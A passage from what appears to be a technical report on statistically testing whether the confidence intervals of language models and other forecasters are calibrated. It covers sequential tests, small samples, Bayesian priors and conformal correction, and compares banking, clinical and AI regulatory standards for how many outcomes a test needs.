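Adding the halfway look doesn't require a higher final threshold, because the single test's false-positive rate was only 3.4%, below the permitted 5%. If the coverage is 79%, the evaluator has a 45% chance of finishing after thirty items. Betting is the better choice unless the evaluator knows how many items will resolve and can resist looking between the planned looks.

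Even the single test can sometimes end early. In the order above, the eleventh miss comes at item 55, so the last five outcomes can't change the verdict. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) extends this idea by using the predicted probability that the final test will reject to decide whether to stop before the verdict is certain.

### When outcomes arrive late or out of order

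A bet is fair only if a calibrated model's chance of a miss is 10% given everything the evaluator has already seen. This assumption is reasonable when the model receives each outcome before it states its next interval, but it may be false when the model states new intervals before earlier outcomes arrive. If the model states all sixty intervals on the same day and steel prices then jump, the first few misses make further misses more likely, and the stake can grow too easily even if the model is calibrated.

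*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simply multiplying the factors fails for forecasts that look more than one period ahead. It describes two repairs, a stricter stopping rule and a modified stake, and finds that the modified stake grows much more slowly. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, also adjust the stopping rule for pending outcomes. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* instead divides the items into separate sequences, spaced so that each outcome arrives before the next forecast in its sequence, and averages their stakes. With sixty intervals from the same day, every sequence would have one item and the average could never exceed 2.1, so the test couldn't reject anything without some assumption of independence.

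If only items in the same city are related, the evaluator can average the factors within each city and multiply the averages across cities. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, however closely related they are. Suppose again that one of the twelve cities has four misses, another has three and four more have one each. The final stake is then 2.2 instead of 5.9.

Some kinds of item also resolve sooner than others. In the earlier building-cost example, the intervals covered 98% of road costs and 82% of tunnel costs, for an average of 90%. If thirty tunnels finished first, the stake against 79% would have a 19% chance of reaching 20 before any road was complete, even though coverage over the whole mixture is correct. Roads usually finish first, which creates the opposite problem. Thirty road projects without a miss would shrink the stake to 0.02, and the tunnels would then have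 to multiply it by 1,000 to reach 20. Keeping a separate stake for each kind of project avoids this, and the evaluator can reject the model if the average of the two stakes reaches 20.

The bias is worse when the answer determines how soon the item resolves. Suppose sixty repairs start on the same day and a calibrated model gives each the same 90% interval, from 10 to 50 days. Until day 10, every repair that finishes is a miss. Five of these early misses would raise the stake to 41, and there is an 18% chance of at least five. To prevent this, the evaluator can put the repairs in random order beforehand and bet on them in that order, waiting for each to finish before counting the next.

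## What to do when too few items resolve

Sometimes no test can reach a verdict. Suppose a model gives 95% intervals for the effects of rare events, eight items have resolved, and all eight true values lie inside. A calibrated model would produce this record 66% of the time, but a model with a true coverage of 80% would produce it 17% of the time. The 95% lower bound on true coverage is

0.05^(1/8) ≈ 69%.

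Eight hits out of eight are therefore consistent with any true coverage from 69% to 100%, but they do rule out very poor calibration. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals for causal effects covered 46% of the true values, and a model with that coverage would get eight hits out of eight only 0.2% of the time.

The evaluator was unlikely to learn much more from eight items, whatever the outcomes. A one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% rejects the claim of 95% coverage when three or more of the eight intervals miss, and a model whose true coverage is 80% misses that often only 20% of the time. Without more items, the evaluator can draw stronger conclusions only by adding assumptions.

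### Testing a lower confidence level

The evaluator can also ask the model for 80% intervals. A calibrated model would average 1.6 misses in eight items with 80% intervals, compared with 0.4 with 95% intervals. But the test then needs five misses to reject calibration, so the change doesn't help with eight items. If the errors are normal and twice as spread out as the model claims, the test detects the overconfidence 41% of the time with 80% intervals and 52% with 95% intervals.

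Testing intervals at a lower confidence level helps more when the evaluator has some resolved items but people rely on 99% intervals. It takes about 300 items to show that 99% intervals have a true coverage above 97%. If the errors are normally distributed, an equally strict test for 80% intervals is to show that their true coverage is above 72%, which takes about 180 items.

This assumes that the error distribution used for the model's intervals has the right shape beyond the 80% interval. Suppose that distribution is normal, but the actual errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the 80% intervals cover exactly 80%, the 99% intervals cover only 95.4%, so they miss nearly five times as often as they should. Testing only 80% intervals would not reveal this, however many items resolved.

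### Substitute items

Another option is to test the model on substitute questions whose answers are already known or will be known soon, such as questions about events after its training data ends, forecasts for next month instead of next decade, or easier questions. This assumes that the model is about as well calibrated on the substitutes as on the items that matter.

Easier questions are a bad substitute for items that haven't resolved. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which an American would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability can be calculated from official life tables, so each question gives the true coverage of a range, whereas an ordinary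 item gives only a hit or a miss. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the twenty-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Someone who tested only the twenty-year range would have concluded that the models were too cautious.

Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*, and it also occurs in people. Michael and colleagues explain that when difficulty changes, confidence changes less than accuracy does. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the six chat models, so it may be smaller in current models.

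Calibration can also differ greatly between subjects. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% intervals for statistics on personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Depending on the model and its reasoning effort, the intervals covered 9–44% of the true values. GPT-5.2's covered 20%. If its errors were normally distributed, they were almost eight times as spread out as its intervals implied. For GPT-5.1, its predecessor, the factor was about 1.4 on both news questions and economics experiments. The wording may explain part of the difference, because a model asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage might give the sampling error a survey would report, which is much smaller than the model's own uncertainty.

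Calibration carried over inconsistently in three other papers from 2026, though these concern confidence in single answers, not intervals. *Beyond Calibration* reports that translating tasks into another language hardly changed GPT-5.4's calibration but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's somewhat worse on factual questions. In *CALIBER*, training a model to state better confidence on mathematics problems also improved its calibration on science and trivia questions, though the model could still be better calibrated on one subject than another. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, a method for predicting confidence from a model's internal activity transferred to datasets similar to the one it learned from, but the results were highly inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics. A substitute in another language therefore seems safer than one that requires another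 kind of reasoning.

Forecasts that resolve quickly can be misleading, because calibration can get worse as forecasts reach further ahead. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares three statistical models of birth rates. In populations with moderately low fertility, the coverage of one model's 80% intervals declined with distance, to about 63% in the last five years of the forecast. An evaluator who checked only the early years would have missed most of this decline.

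Substitutes are more useful for rejecting a model than for approving it. If a model's intervals are too narrow on easy, short-range questions, they will probably be too narrow on hard, long-range ones. Good coverage on the substitutes is much weaker evidence of good coverage on the real items. That evidence is stronger if the evaluator finds that earlier models' coverage on the substitutes matched their coverage on real items. Finding that substitutes and real items rank models similarly, as in Siddiqui and Perera's call-centre study, helps less, because the rankings can agree even when coverage differs.

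### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods combine the eight items with what the evaluator believed beforehand. A convenient way to express that belief is a *beta distribution*, which works like a record of imaginary items. Beta(a, b) stands for a hits and b misses, and its average is a/(a + b). After h real hits and m real misses, the evaluator's belief about the true coverage becomes

Beta(a + h, b + m).

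Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every coverage from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After eight hits and no misses, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 90%. The probability that true coverage is below 90% is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the probability that it is at least 90% is 61%.

The table compares this with two stronger priors, each worth twenty imaginary items. The sceptical prior is centred on 80% coverage and the trusting one on 95%.

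| Prior | Average coverage, before → after eight hits | Probability that coverage is at least 90%, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% → 90% | 10% → 61% |
| Sceptical, Beta(16, 4) | 80% → 86% | 12% → 28% |
| Trusting, Beta(19, 1) | 95% → 96% | 86% → 94% |

Two evaluators with different priors see the same eight hits and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is adequate, and both are fairly sure. With 200 items and ten misses, the three averages would lie between 93.6% and 95.0%, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

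Published results can make the choice of prior less arbitrary. None of the eleven models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 90% coverage with 90% intervals, which favours the sceptical prior. But they also found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so a prior based on older models may be too pessimistic about a new one. The evaluator should report the result under several priors, including one the model's critics would accept.

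### Pooling across models or item types

*Pooling* takes the prior from related data. Suppose an evaluator has a few items of each of several types. A *hierarchical model* assumes that the types' true coverages vary around a common average, and moves each type's estimate towards that average. A simple version is

estimated coverage = (hits + s × average) / (items + s),

where s is the number of items the average is worth. If the other types average 85% and s is 20, a type with eight hits in eight gets an estimate of 25/28, or 89%. With s = 2, it gets 97%.

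The evaluator estimates s from the data. If coverage differs little between types, s is large, and the estimate for each type depends heavily on results from the others. With only three or four types, the data give a poor estimate of how much coverage differs between them, so s is mostly a guess. The same method can combine several models' results on one type of item, if the evaluator has reason to think the models make similar errors.

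Pooling fails when the type that matters is unlike the rest. The fertility forecasts had nearly correct coverage on average, yet one model's 95% intervals contained every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of them. With ten independent observations per population, a calibrated model's intervals would by chance contain every observation in 60% of populations and fewer than 80% in only about 1%. Moving the worst populations' coverage estimates towards the average would make their intervals look better calibrated than they are.

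### Borrowing from harder items

Banks have a similar problem with loans to very safe borrowers, who may go years without a default. An estimated default rate of zero would be absurd, so *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes using an upper confidence bound instead. Its example has 100 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, none of whom defaulted during the year.

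The method assumes only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so that A's default rate is no higher than B's and B's is no higher than C's. The most pessimistic case for A is then that all three rates are equal, which lets the bank treat all 800 borrowers as one group. The 95% upper bound for A is

1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.37%.

A's bound would have been 3.0% if the bank had used only the 100 borrowers in A. The bank can use the 700 borrowers in B and C to calculate B's bound, but only the 300 in C to calculate C's.

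| 95% upper bound on the yearly default rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults, independent borrowers | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| Two defaults in B and one in C, independent borrowers | 0.97% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| No defaults, related borrowers | 1.31% | 1.45% | 2.78% |
| No defaults in five years, related borrowers | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.37% |

The related borrowers are all exposed to the state of the economy, and their asset values have a correlation of 12%. This makes one year without defaults much weaker evidence, because it may just have been a good year for the economy, but five such years are far more convincing.

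The bound depends as much on the choice of confidence level as on the data. With no defaults and independent borrowers, A's bound is 0.09% at a confidence level of 50% and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate levels but leave the choice open. *Estimation of Default Probability for Low Default Portfolios* (Dzidzevičiūtė, 2012) compared methods on Lithuanian credit data and found Pluto and Tasche's version without correlation among the most suitable. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2013) suggested a Bayesian estimate with a neutral prior as an alternative to the bounds.

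An AI evaluator can apply the same idea to misses. Suppose the eight items belong to a type on which the model should miss no more often than on forty harder items. If it misses none of the 48, the lower bound on its coverage for the eight-item type rises from 69% to 94%. If it misses only two, both among the harder items, the bound is 87%.

This works only when harder items are used to support a claim about easier ones. High-stakes items are often the hardest, like grade C, so no other items can support a claim about them. The ranking may also be wrong. If B had two defaults and C none, the 75% bounds would be 0.56% for B and 0.46% for C, which would contradict the assumption that C is riskier. Pluto and Tasche had no rule for when a bank should doubt its ranking because of such a result. They also thought the method would add little to backtesting, because a bank's own estimates would normally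 be well below such cautious bounds. For an AI model, too, the bound is better as a cautious replacement for the stated miss rate than as a test of it.

### Correcting the intervals instead of testing them

If the evaluator expects the intervals to be too narrow, it may be better to use the resolved items to widen them than to test them. *Conformal adjustment* does this without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, and it brought coverage close to the nominal level in Epstein and colleagues' study.

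The evaluator first gives each resolved item a score, such as the distance between the true value and the middle of the interval, divided by half the interval's width. A score above 1 is a miss. The scores are then put in order, and with n items and a target coverage of C, the evaluator finds the score in position

k = (n + 1) × C, rounded up,

and multiplies the width of every future interval by it. In the invented example, n is 60 and C is 90%, so k is 55. Eleven of the sixty scores are above 1. If the 55th smallest is 1.3, the evaluator makes future intervals 1.3 times as wide, which would have left only five misses in the sixty.

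The method works because a new item's score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps between and around the n old scores, if the new item comes from the same source as the old ones. The probability that its score is no higher than the kth smallest old score is therefore k/(n + 1).

This is also why the method needs a minimum number of items. With nine items and a 90% target, k is 9, so the method uses the largest score. With eight, k is still 9, but there is no ninth score, so only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee 90% coverage. The minimum is therefore nine items for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With the eight items at the start of this section, widening by the largest score guarantees an average coverage of only 8/9, or 89%.

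Hobor and colleagues used about 30% of their questions for the correction and the rest to check it. Coverage rose from at most 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model and subject. Their formula would make the intervals four to ten times as wide, rather than the two to five times they report, because it extends the interval by two to five times the full original width on each side of the best guess. The larger figure also fits the very low original coverage better. They recommend at least fifteen items for each correction, but the 95% guarantee requires nineteen. With fifteen, using the largest score guarantees about 94% coverage.

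### How far the corrected coverage can fall short

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of items that the evaluator might have used for the correction, so any one set may produce intervals that are too narrow or too wide. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage after correction follows a beta distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k). With 100 items and a 90% target, about 46% of corrections give a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% give one below 86%.

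The same distribution gives the level that coverage will exceed 95% of the time:

| Target | Items used for the correction | Coverage exceeded 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 72% |
| 90% | 60 | 83% |
| 90% | 100 | 85% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 88% |
| 95% | 19 | 85% |
| 99% | 99 | 97% |

With nine items, an evaluator can therefore calculate finite 90% intervals but can't be confident that they cover even three-quarters of future values.

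Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The evaluator chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then uses the smallest score that meets both. For 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, an evaluator with 100 items would use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. If the errors are normally distributed, this makes the intervals about a fifth wider. The rule requires at least 29 items for a minimum coverage of 90% and 299 for 99%, the same numbers that the coverage test requires when every interval contains the true value. So correcting the intervals doesn't remove the need for enough items if the user needs assurance about this particular model rather than an average.

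Learning the correction from a different set of items is risky. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrected small models' confidence in their answers to mathematics problems. Before correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 62 percentage points on a hard set of problems and 17 on an easier set. A correction learned on the easier set reduced the gap on the hard set to 41 points, but one learned on the hard set reduced it to 6. The correction learned on the hard set raised the gap on the easier set from 17 points to 36.

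Ma and colleagues also found that corrections needed fewer examples on the hard set. A model answers most easy problems confidently and correctly, so a small sample of them reveals little about overconfidence. Ma and colleagues advise matching the examples to the model and to the difficulty of the questions it will answer.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports partial success in transferring a related method, which sets a confidence threshold above which a system may answer, from one test to another. With a threshold learned on one multiple-choice test, the system could answer 28.8% of the questions on another, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was learned on that second test. When a threshold learned on one set of open-ended questions was applied to another set, the system could answer none of them. The paper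 attributes this to differences between the sets, but thresholds learned only from the second set's own labels also failed, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

### When no result could be good enough

An evaluator can sometimes tell that there are too few items before learning any outcomes. In part of their study of 51 languages, Yao and colleagues had 83 labelled requests per language and wanted 90% confidence that at most 5% of automatic answers were wrong. Their procedure started with the strictest threshold, which allowed an automatic answer only if the AI service gave it a probability of at least 99%. If that threshold passed, it tried the next lower one, and it stopped at the first failure.

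Even with no errors, the strictest threshold needed 45 automatic answers to pass, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. (For 95% confidence, it would have needed 59.) In MASSIVE, the dataset of requests to voice assistants, no language had more than 26 automatic answers at that threshold, so the procedure stopped at once in every language. Testing all fifty thresholds separately, with a stricter limit for each, required at least 122 automatic answers without an error, but only 83 requests were available.

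The number of automatic answers depends only on the probabilities the service states, so anyone could have counted them before paying for labels. An evaluator of intervals can similarly check whether a perfect record on the available items would be enough to support the claim. If not, the evaluator can find more items, accept a weaker claim, or skip the test.

Yao and colleagues had also decided in advance that if no threshold passed, the system would send every request to a person. That is safe but expensive, since most of the answers were correct. Without such a rule, people may treat an inconclusive test as permission to go ahead.

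### Reporting an inconclusive result

Reporting only that "we found no evidence of miscalibration" would be accurate for the eight hits but uninformative, because it would also be accurate for a test with no items. A useful report gives the number of items and misses, the range of true coverage consistent with them, and the chance that the test would have detected an error large enough to matter. It also identifies which conclusions depend on an added assumption. Hobor and colleagues still show results for groups with fewer than fifteen calibration items but mark them as statistically insufficient, which is better than omitting them or presenting them like the rest.

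The evaluator should also report how many more items would settle the question. Showing that the 95% intervals cover at least 90% takes at least 29 items with no misses, so after 8 hits the next 21 items must all be hits. A calibrated model has only a 34% chance of that. To have an 80% chance of success, the evaluator should plan for about 180 items in total and allow some misses.

For the eight items, the report might read:

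> All eight of the model's 95% intervals contained the true value. If the items are independent, we can say with 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 69%. We can't tell whether it reaches the 90% that users need. A model with 80% coverage would have passed our test four times in five. The probability that coverage is at least 90% ranges from 28% to 94%, depending on the prior. Until about 180 items have resolved, an engineer will review every decision that relies on these intervals.

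## What regulators accept as enough

Bank supervisors have had a procedure for inconclusive tests since 1996. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards national regulators turn into law, compares 250 daily trading results with a bank's 99% value at risk (VaR). Regulators in other fields seldom specify how many outcomes a test needs, and the main official texts on AI contain no such number.

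### Green, amber and red

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the current boundaries. A risk model with up to four exceptions (the banks' word for misses) is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. Like the exact test for sixty items, the boundaries come from the binomial distribution. Amber begins at five exceptions, the first count for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer (the exact figure is 95.88%). Red begins at ten, where that chance reaches 99.99%.

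Starting amber at five exceptions is stricter than a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, because an accurate model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. The 95.88% includes records with exactly five exceptions, which already count as amber. A 5% test would start amber at six.

Sorting the Committee's error probabilities by zone gives this table:

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
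|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would fail 10.8% of accurate models and pass 12.8% of models with only 97% coverage. Rejecting at seven or more would fail 1.4% of accurate models but pass 37.5% of those with 97% coverage.

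The Basel Committee writes that accepting green-zone results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. That is fair for models with coverage of 97% or less. But a model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, and it stays in the green zone 44% of the time.

### Why there are three zones

*Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains that no single threshold gives both a low chance of rejecting accurate models and a low chance of accepting inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee therefore drew firm conclusions only from results in the two outer zones and treated a result in the middle zone as a reason to ask for more information.

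It also admitted that tests of this kind have limited power and told national supervisors to remember this when they interpret results. It still preferred a clear but imperfect rule to pure judgement or to a standard that gave banks no incentive to improve their models.

Telling 97% coverage from 99% is worthwhile because, by Campbell's calculation, mistaking the first for the second makes a bank's capital requirement about a fifth too small if the bank's results are normally distributed. The Committee chose to test at 99%, despite the advantages of a lower level, because banks' capital requirements used that level.

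### A penalty that grows with the count

A bank multiplies its modelled risk by a set number to get its capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone and rises to 2.00 in the red zone. (In 1996 it rose from 3 to 4, which is the same proportion.) The Committee wanted each increase to be large enough to bring the model back to a 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and in a normal distribution the 99% point lies about 1.13 times as far out as the 98% point. This is the same conversion from coverage to width that gave the factor *k* for language models. Repeating it for the other counts reproduces the Committee's schedule almost exactly:

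| Exceptions | Multiplier | Increase over green | Increase implied by a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.70 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 17% | 18% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 25% | 26% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% | 33% at exactly ten |

The Basel Committee says that concern about heavy tails was an important factor in choosing the increments, but their sizes don't appear to reflect it. If losses followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, five exceptions would call for an increase of about 30%, not the Committee's 13%.

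Unlike a pass or fail result, a graded penalty can still make up for most of a bank's error when no single year's count can establish that the error exists. Suppose losses are normal and a bank's true coverage is 97%. Its modelled risk should be about 24% higher, and the multiplier adds about 21% on average across all the counts the bank might get. An accurate bank is also penalized in some unlucky years, but its average increase is less than 2%.

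### Who has to explain an amber result

In the 1996 framework, an amber result raises a bank's multiplier unless the bank can show that it shouldn't, though the Committee said it did not want to punish bad luck. The framework lists evidence a bank might offer, including separate tests for different parts of its trading, tests at other confidence levels, and an explanation of every exception. A loss far beyond the VaR is more worrying than one just beyond it.

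The right response depends on the explanation. If the bank's systems recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly, the model has a basic fault and the higher multiplier should apply. Models are commonly too coarse for some instruments, but the higher multiplier should also apply to a bank that has this problem more than others do. Nearly every bank's model may have missed an unexpected burst of volatility, so missing it doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs a redesign.

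The Basel Committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, is firmer. In the amber zone, supervisors will raise the bank's multiplier, and the number of exceptions should generally guide the size of the increase. In the red zone, they automatically raise the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model.

The 1996 framework allows one excuse for a bank in the red zone. If a sudden change in the markets caused all ten exceptions, the supervisor might respond differently than to ten separate incidents. This is again the problem of the effective number of items, because one event caused many misses. The Committee handled it by judgement and allowed the excuse only in "the most extraordinary circumstances", presumably because any bank with ten exceptions has a reason to blame the market.

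The Basel Committee's counting rules make the test harder to pass than the binomial figures imply. Each bank must count exceptions twice, once using its actual profits and losses and once using those it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged, and the larger count determines its zone. A day with no VaR figure or no result counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve a bank's record.

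The bank also repeats the count every quarter, using the latest twelve months. With one count a year, an accurate model would have a 37% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in four years. The extra quarterly counts can only raise that chance.

### Looser limits for trading desks

Banks must also test each trading desk that uses an internal model. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in twelve months, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. A desk with an accurate model would average about 2.5 and 6 exceptions, so these limits are lenient. According to the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of results would stay within the first limit 52% of the time, and one with 97% coverage would do so 96% of the time.

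The second limit adds little if profits and losses are normally distributed. A desk would average 12.5 exceptions at the 99% level if its true volatility were 1.4 times the volatility assumed in its model, but it would average 30 at the 97.5% level only if its true volatility were nearly 1.7 times the assumed value.

There is a reasonable case for loose limits on individual desks. In a bank with fifty accurate desks, about five would reach five exceptions each year by chance. A desk that fails has to use the *standardised approach*, in which regulators' formulas replace the bank's model, which is more drastic than a higher multiplier. The bank-wide test also still applies, and it can catch errors that the desk tests miss if they are large enough to affect the whole bank.

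### Where the rules apply

The count of 250 days against a 99% VaR is well established in national law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already required large US trading banks to do this count every quarter. The desk-level rules come from the newer Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which countries have adopted at different speeds.

The package applies in the European Union from 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which provides three years of relief, to the end of 2029. The relief depends on the European Parliament and the Council not objecting, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. None of the measures described in the regulation's explanatory memorandum changes the limits on exceptions.

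The relief does suspend the consequences of a second desk-level test, *profit and loss attribution*, which checks whether the risk model's daily results match those from the bank's own pricing systems. The European Commission found that desks had trouble passing this test and that their models weren't necessarily at fault, so it is only a monitoring tool until the end of 2029. Wilkes (2026) reported in November, in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, that the European Banking Authority had discussed possible changes to the test at a workshop.

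US agencies proposed their version in March 2026, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Regulatory Capital* (2026). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) explains that the standardised approach would be the default, and that each desk would need prior approval and quarterly tests to use an internal model. Another firm, Jones Day (2026), notes that the attribution test would have no automatic consequences during a three-year transition. The rule was not final at the end of July, when ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's association, was asking for changes. The Commission expects the United Kingdom to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and the internal-model rules from 2028. Canada and Japan had adopted the package by mid-2024.

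Strict conditions can also lead banks not to use their own models. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the European relief has had little effect on such decisions. These choices have several causes, including the demands for price data, so they provide little evidence about the count of exceptions itself.

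### Loans: thousands of borrowers, one economy

Banks also sort borrowers into rating grades, estimate each grade's probability of default within a year, and later compare it with the share that defaulted. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, makes this comparison for loans to small and medium-sized companies. It uses 2,250 yearly records of rating grades from 45 banks between 2017 and 2024, and the median grade had 1,140 borrowers.

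The first test was a one-sided binomial test with a 5% false-alarm rate, which checks only for default probabilities that are too low. It rejected 13.4% of the grades, which held 16.7% of the money lent. But borrowers default together in a bad economy, and the test assumes that defaults are independent.

In their simulations, this assumption caused more false rejections as the number of borrowers grew. They gave every borrower a correct default probability of 5% and set the correlation between borrowers' creditworthiness at 5%. The test then rejected the correct probability 21.9% of the time with 500 borrowers and 36.8% of the time with 10,000. A larger sample averages out chance differences between individual borrowers, but economic conditions still affect them all, and the test treats any remaining gap between predicted and actual defaults as the bank's error.

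The correction raises the threshold, which is usually 15 defaults for 200 borrowers with a 5% default probability. It rises to 20 with the same 5% correlation between borrowers, and to 27 if good and bad years also tend to persist (an 80% correlation from one year to the next). With that persistence and a correlation of 5–10% between borrowers, the corrected test rejected grades holding only 2.9–3.5% of the money.

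Casellina and colleagues call these exposures miscalibrated, but the corrected test rejected only 64 to 83 of the 2,250 grades. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have rejected about 112 even if every stated probability had been exactly right. Banks' estimates were on average well above the default rates, which makes rejections rarer, so a few of the rejected grades may still be miscalibrated. The result also depends on the assumed correlations, and eight years of data are too few to estimate them. A persistence of 40%, which is closer to what the data suggest, raises the share of grades rejected to 5.5% at a correlation of 5%.

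They also looked for errors that last for years. One test uses the second-highest default rate in eight years, so a single exceptional year can't decide the result. For a grade with a stated default probability of 1%, the test rejects that probability if the second-highest rate is above 2.27%. The test allows for correlation between borrowers but not for persistence. In simulations with a persistence of 40%, its false-alarm rate was about 11% instead of 5%.

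A pass-or-fail result can depend on a single default. One grade had 9,493 borrowers, a stated default probability of 1.54% and 166 defaults, or 1.75%. The binomial test rejected it, which classed about €29 billion of loans as miscalibrated, but by the test's formula the grade would have passed with 165 defaults. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated how correcting all the rejected grades would affect the banks' combined capital ratio, which was 15.7%. It would fall by 0.10 percentage points under the simple test and 0.04 under the corrected one.

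For its own reviews of banks' default models, the European Central Bank specified the *Jeffreys test* in reporting instructions from 2019. With D defaults among N borrowers and a stated probability PD, the p-value is

p = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½),

where F is the cumulative beta distribution. This is a Bayesian calculation with a prior worth one imaginary borrower, half of whom defaulted. The p-value is the resulting probability that the true default rate is no higher than the bank stated. For eleven misses in sixty 90% intervals it would be about 2.3%, compared with 3.4% from the exact binomial test. The two tests give similar results when there are many borrowers, and both assume that defaults are independent.

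### Patients: a hundred events or more

Doctors use models to predict a patient's risk of an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. Researchers check such a model on new patients by comparing the predicted risks with what happened. The usual advice is to count *events*, meaning patients who had the outcome, because researchers can learn little about the accuracy of the predicted risks from a thousand patients if only two of them had heart attacks.

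Most advice on sample size comes from statisticians, not regulators. In 2016 Gary Collins, Emmanuel Ogundimu and Douglas Altman recommended at least 100 events (cases where the predicted outcome occurs) and ideally 200 or more. The same year Ben Van Calster and colleagues advised at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve, which shows whether predictions are right at each level of risk. Richard Riley and colleagues have since argued against any single number and ask researchers to decide how precise the estimate must be, then calculate the sample size from that.

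One of their calculations uses the ratio of observed to expected events. If the predictions are right on average and a share p of N patients have the event, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about

√((1 − p) / (Np)).

With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the standard error of the log of the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.095, so a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.83 to 1.20. The same calculation applies to a model's confidence intervals if each interval that misses the true value counts as an event. An evaluator would then need 1,000 intervals at the 90% level to expect 100 misses. With thirty intervals and three misses, the standard error is 0.55 and the ratio could be from about 0.3 to 2.9, which means a true miss rate between roughly 3% and 29%.

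The Basel test is tiny by this standard. It would take an accurate 99% VaR model 10,000 trading days, or forty years, to produce 100 exceptions. The comparison is a little unfair, because clinical researchers want to estimate the size of an error, while the Basel test only sorts models into three groups.

The US Food and Drug Administration sets no general number of patients or events for checking calibration. In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, it left manufacturers to justify their own sample sizes.

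### AI: accuracy without a number

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 15, which covers accuracy, sets no minimum number of test items, no maximum error and no requirement that stated confidence be calibrated. A provider could therefore declare 90% coverage after testing thirty items or three thousand. The EU has also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

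The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls on developers of the most capable models to run rigorous evaluations with reproducible results, but it sets no minimum number of test items. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risk recommends reporting measures of uncertainty with test results and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

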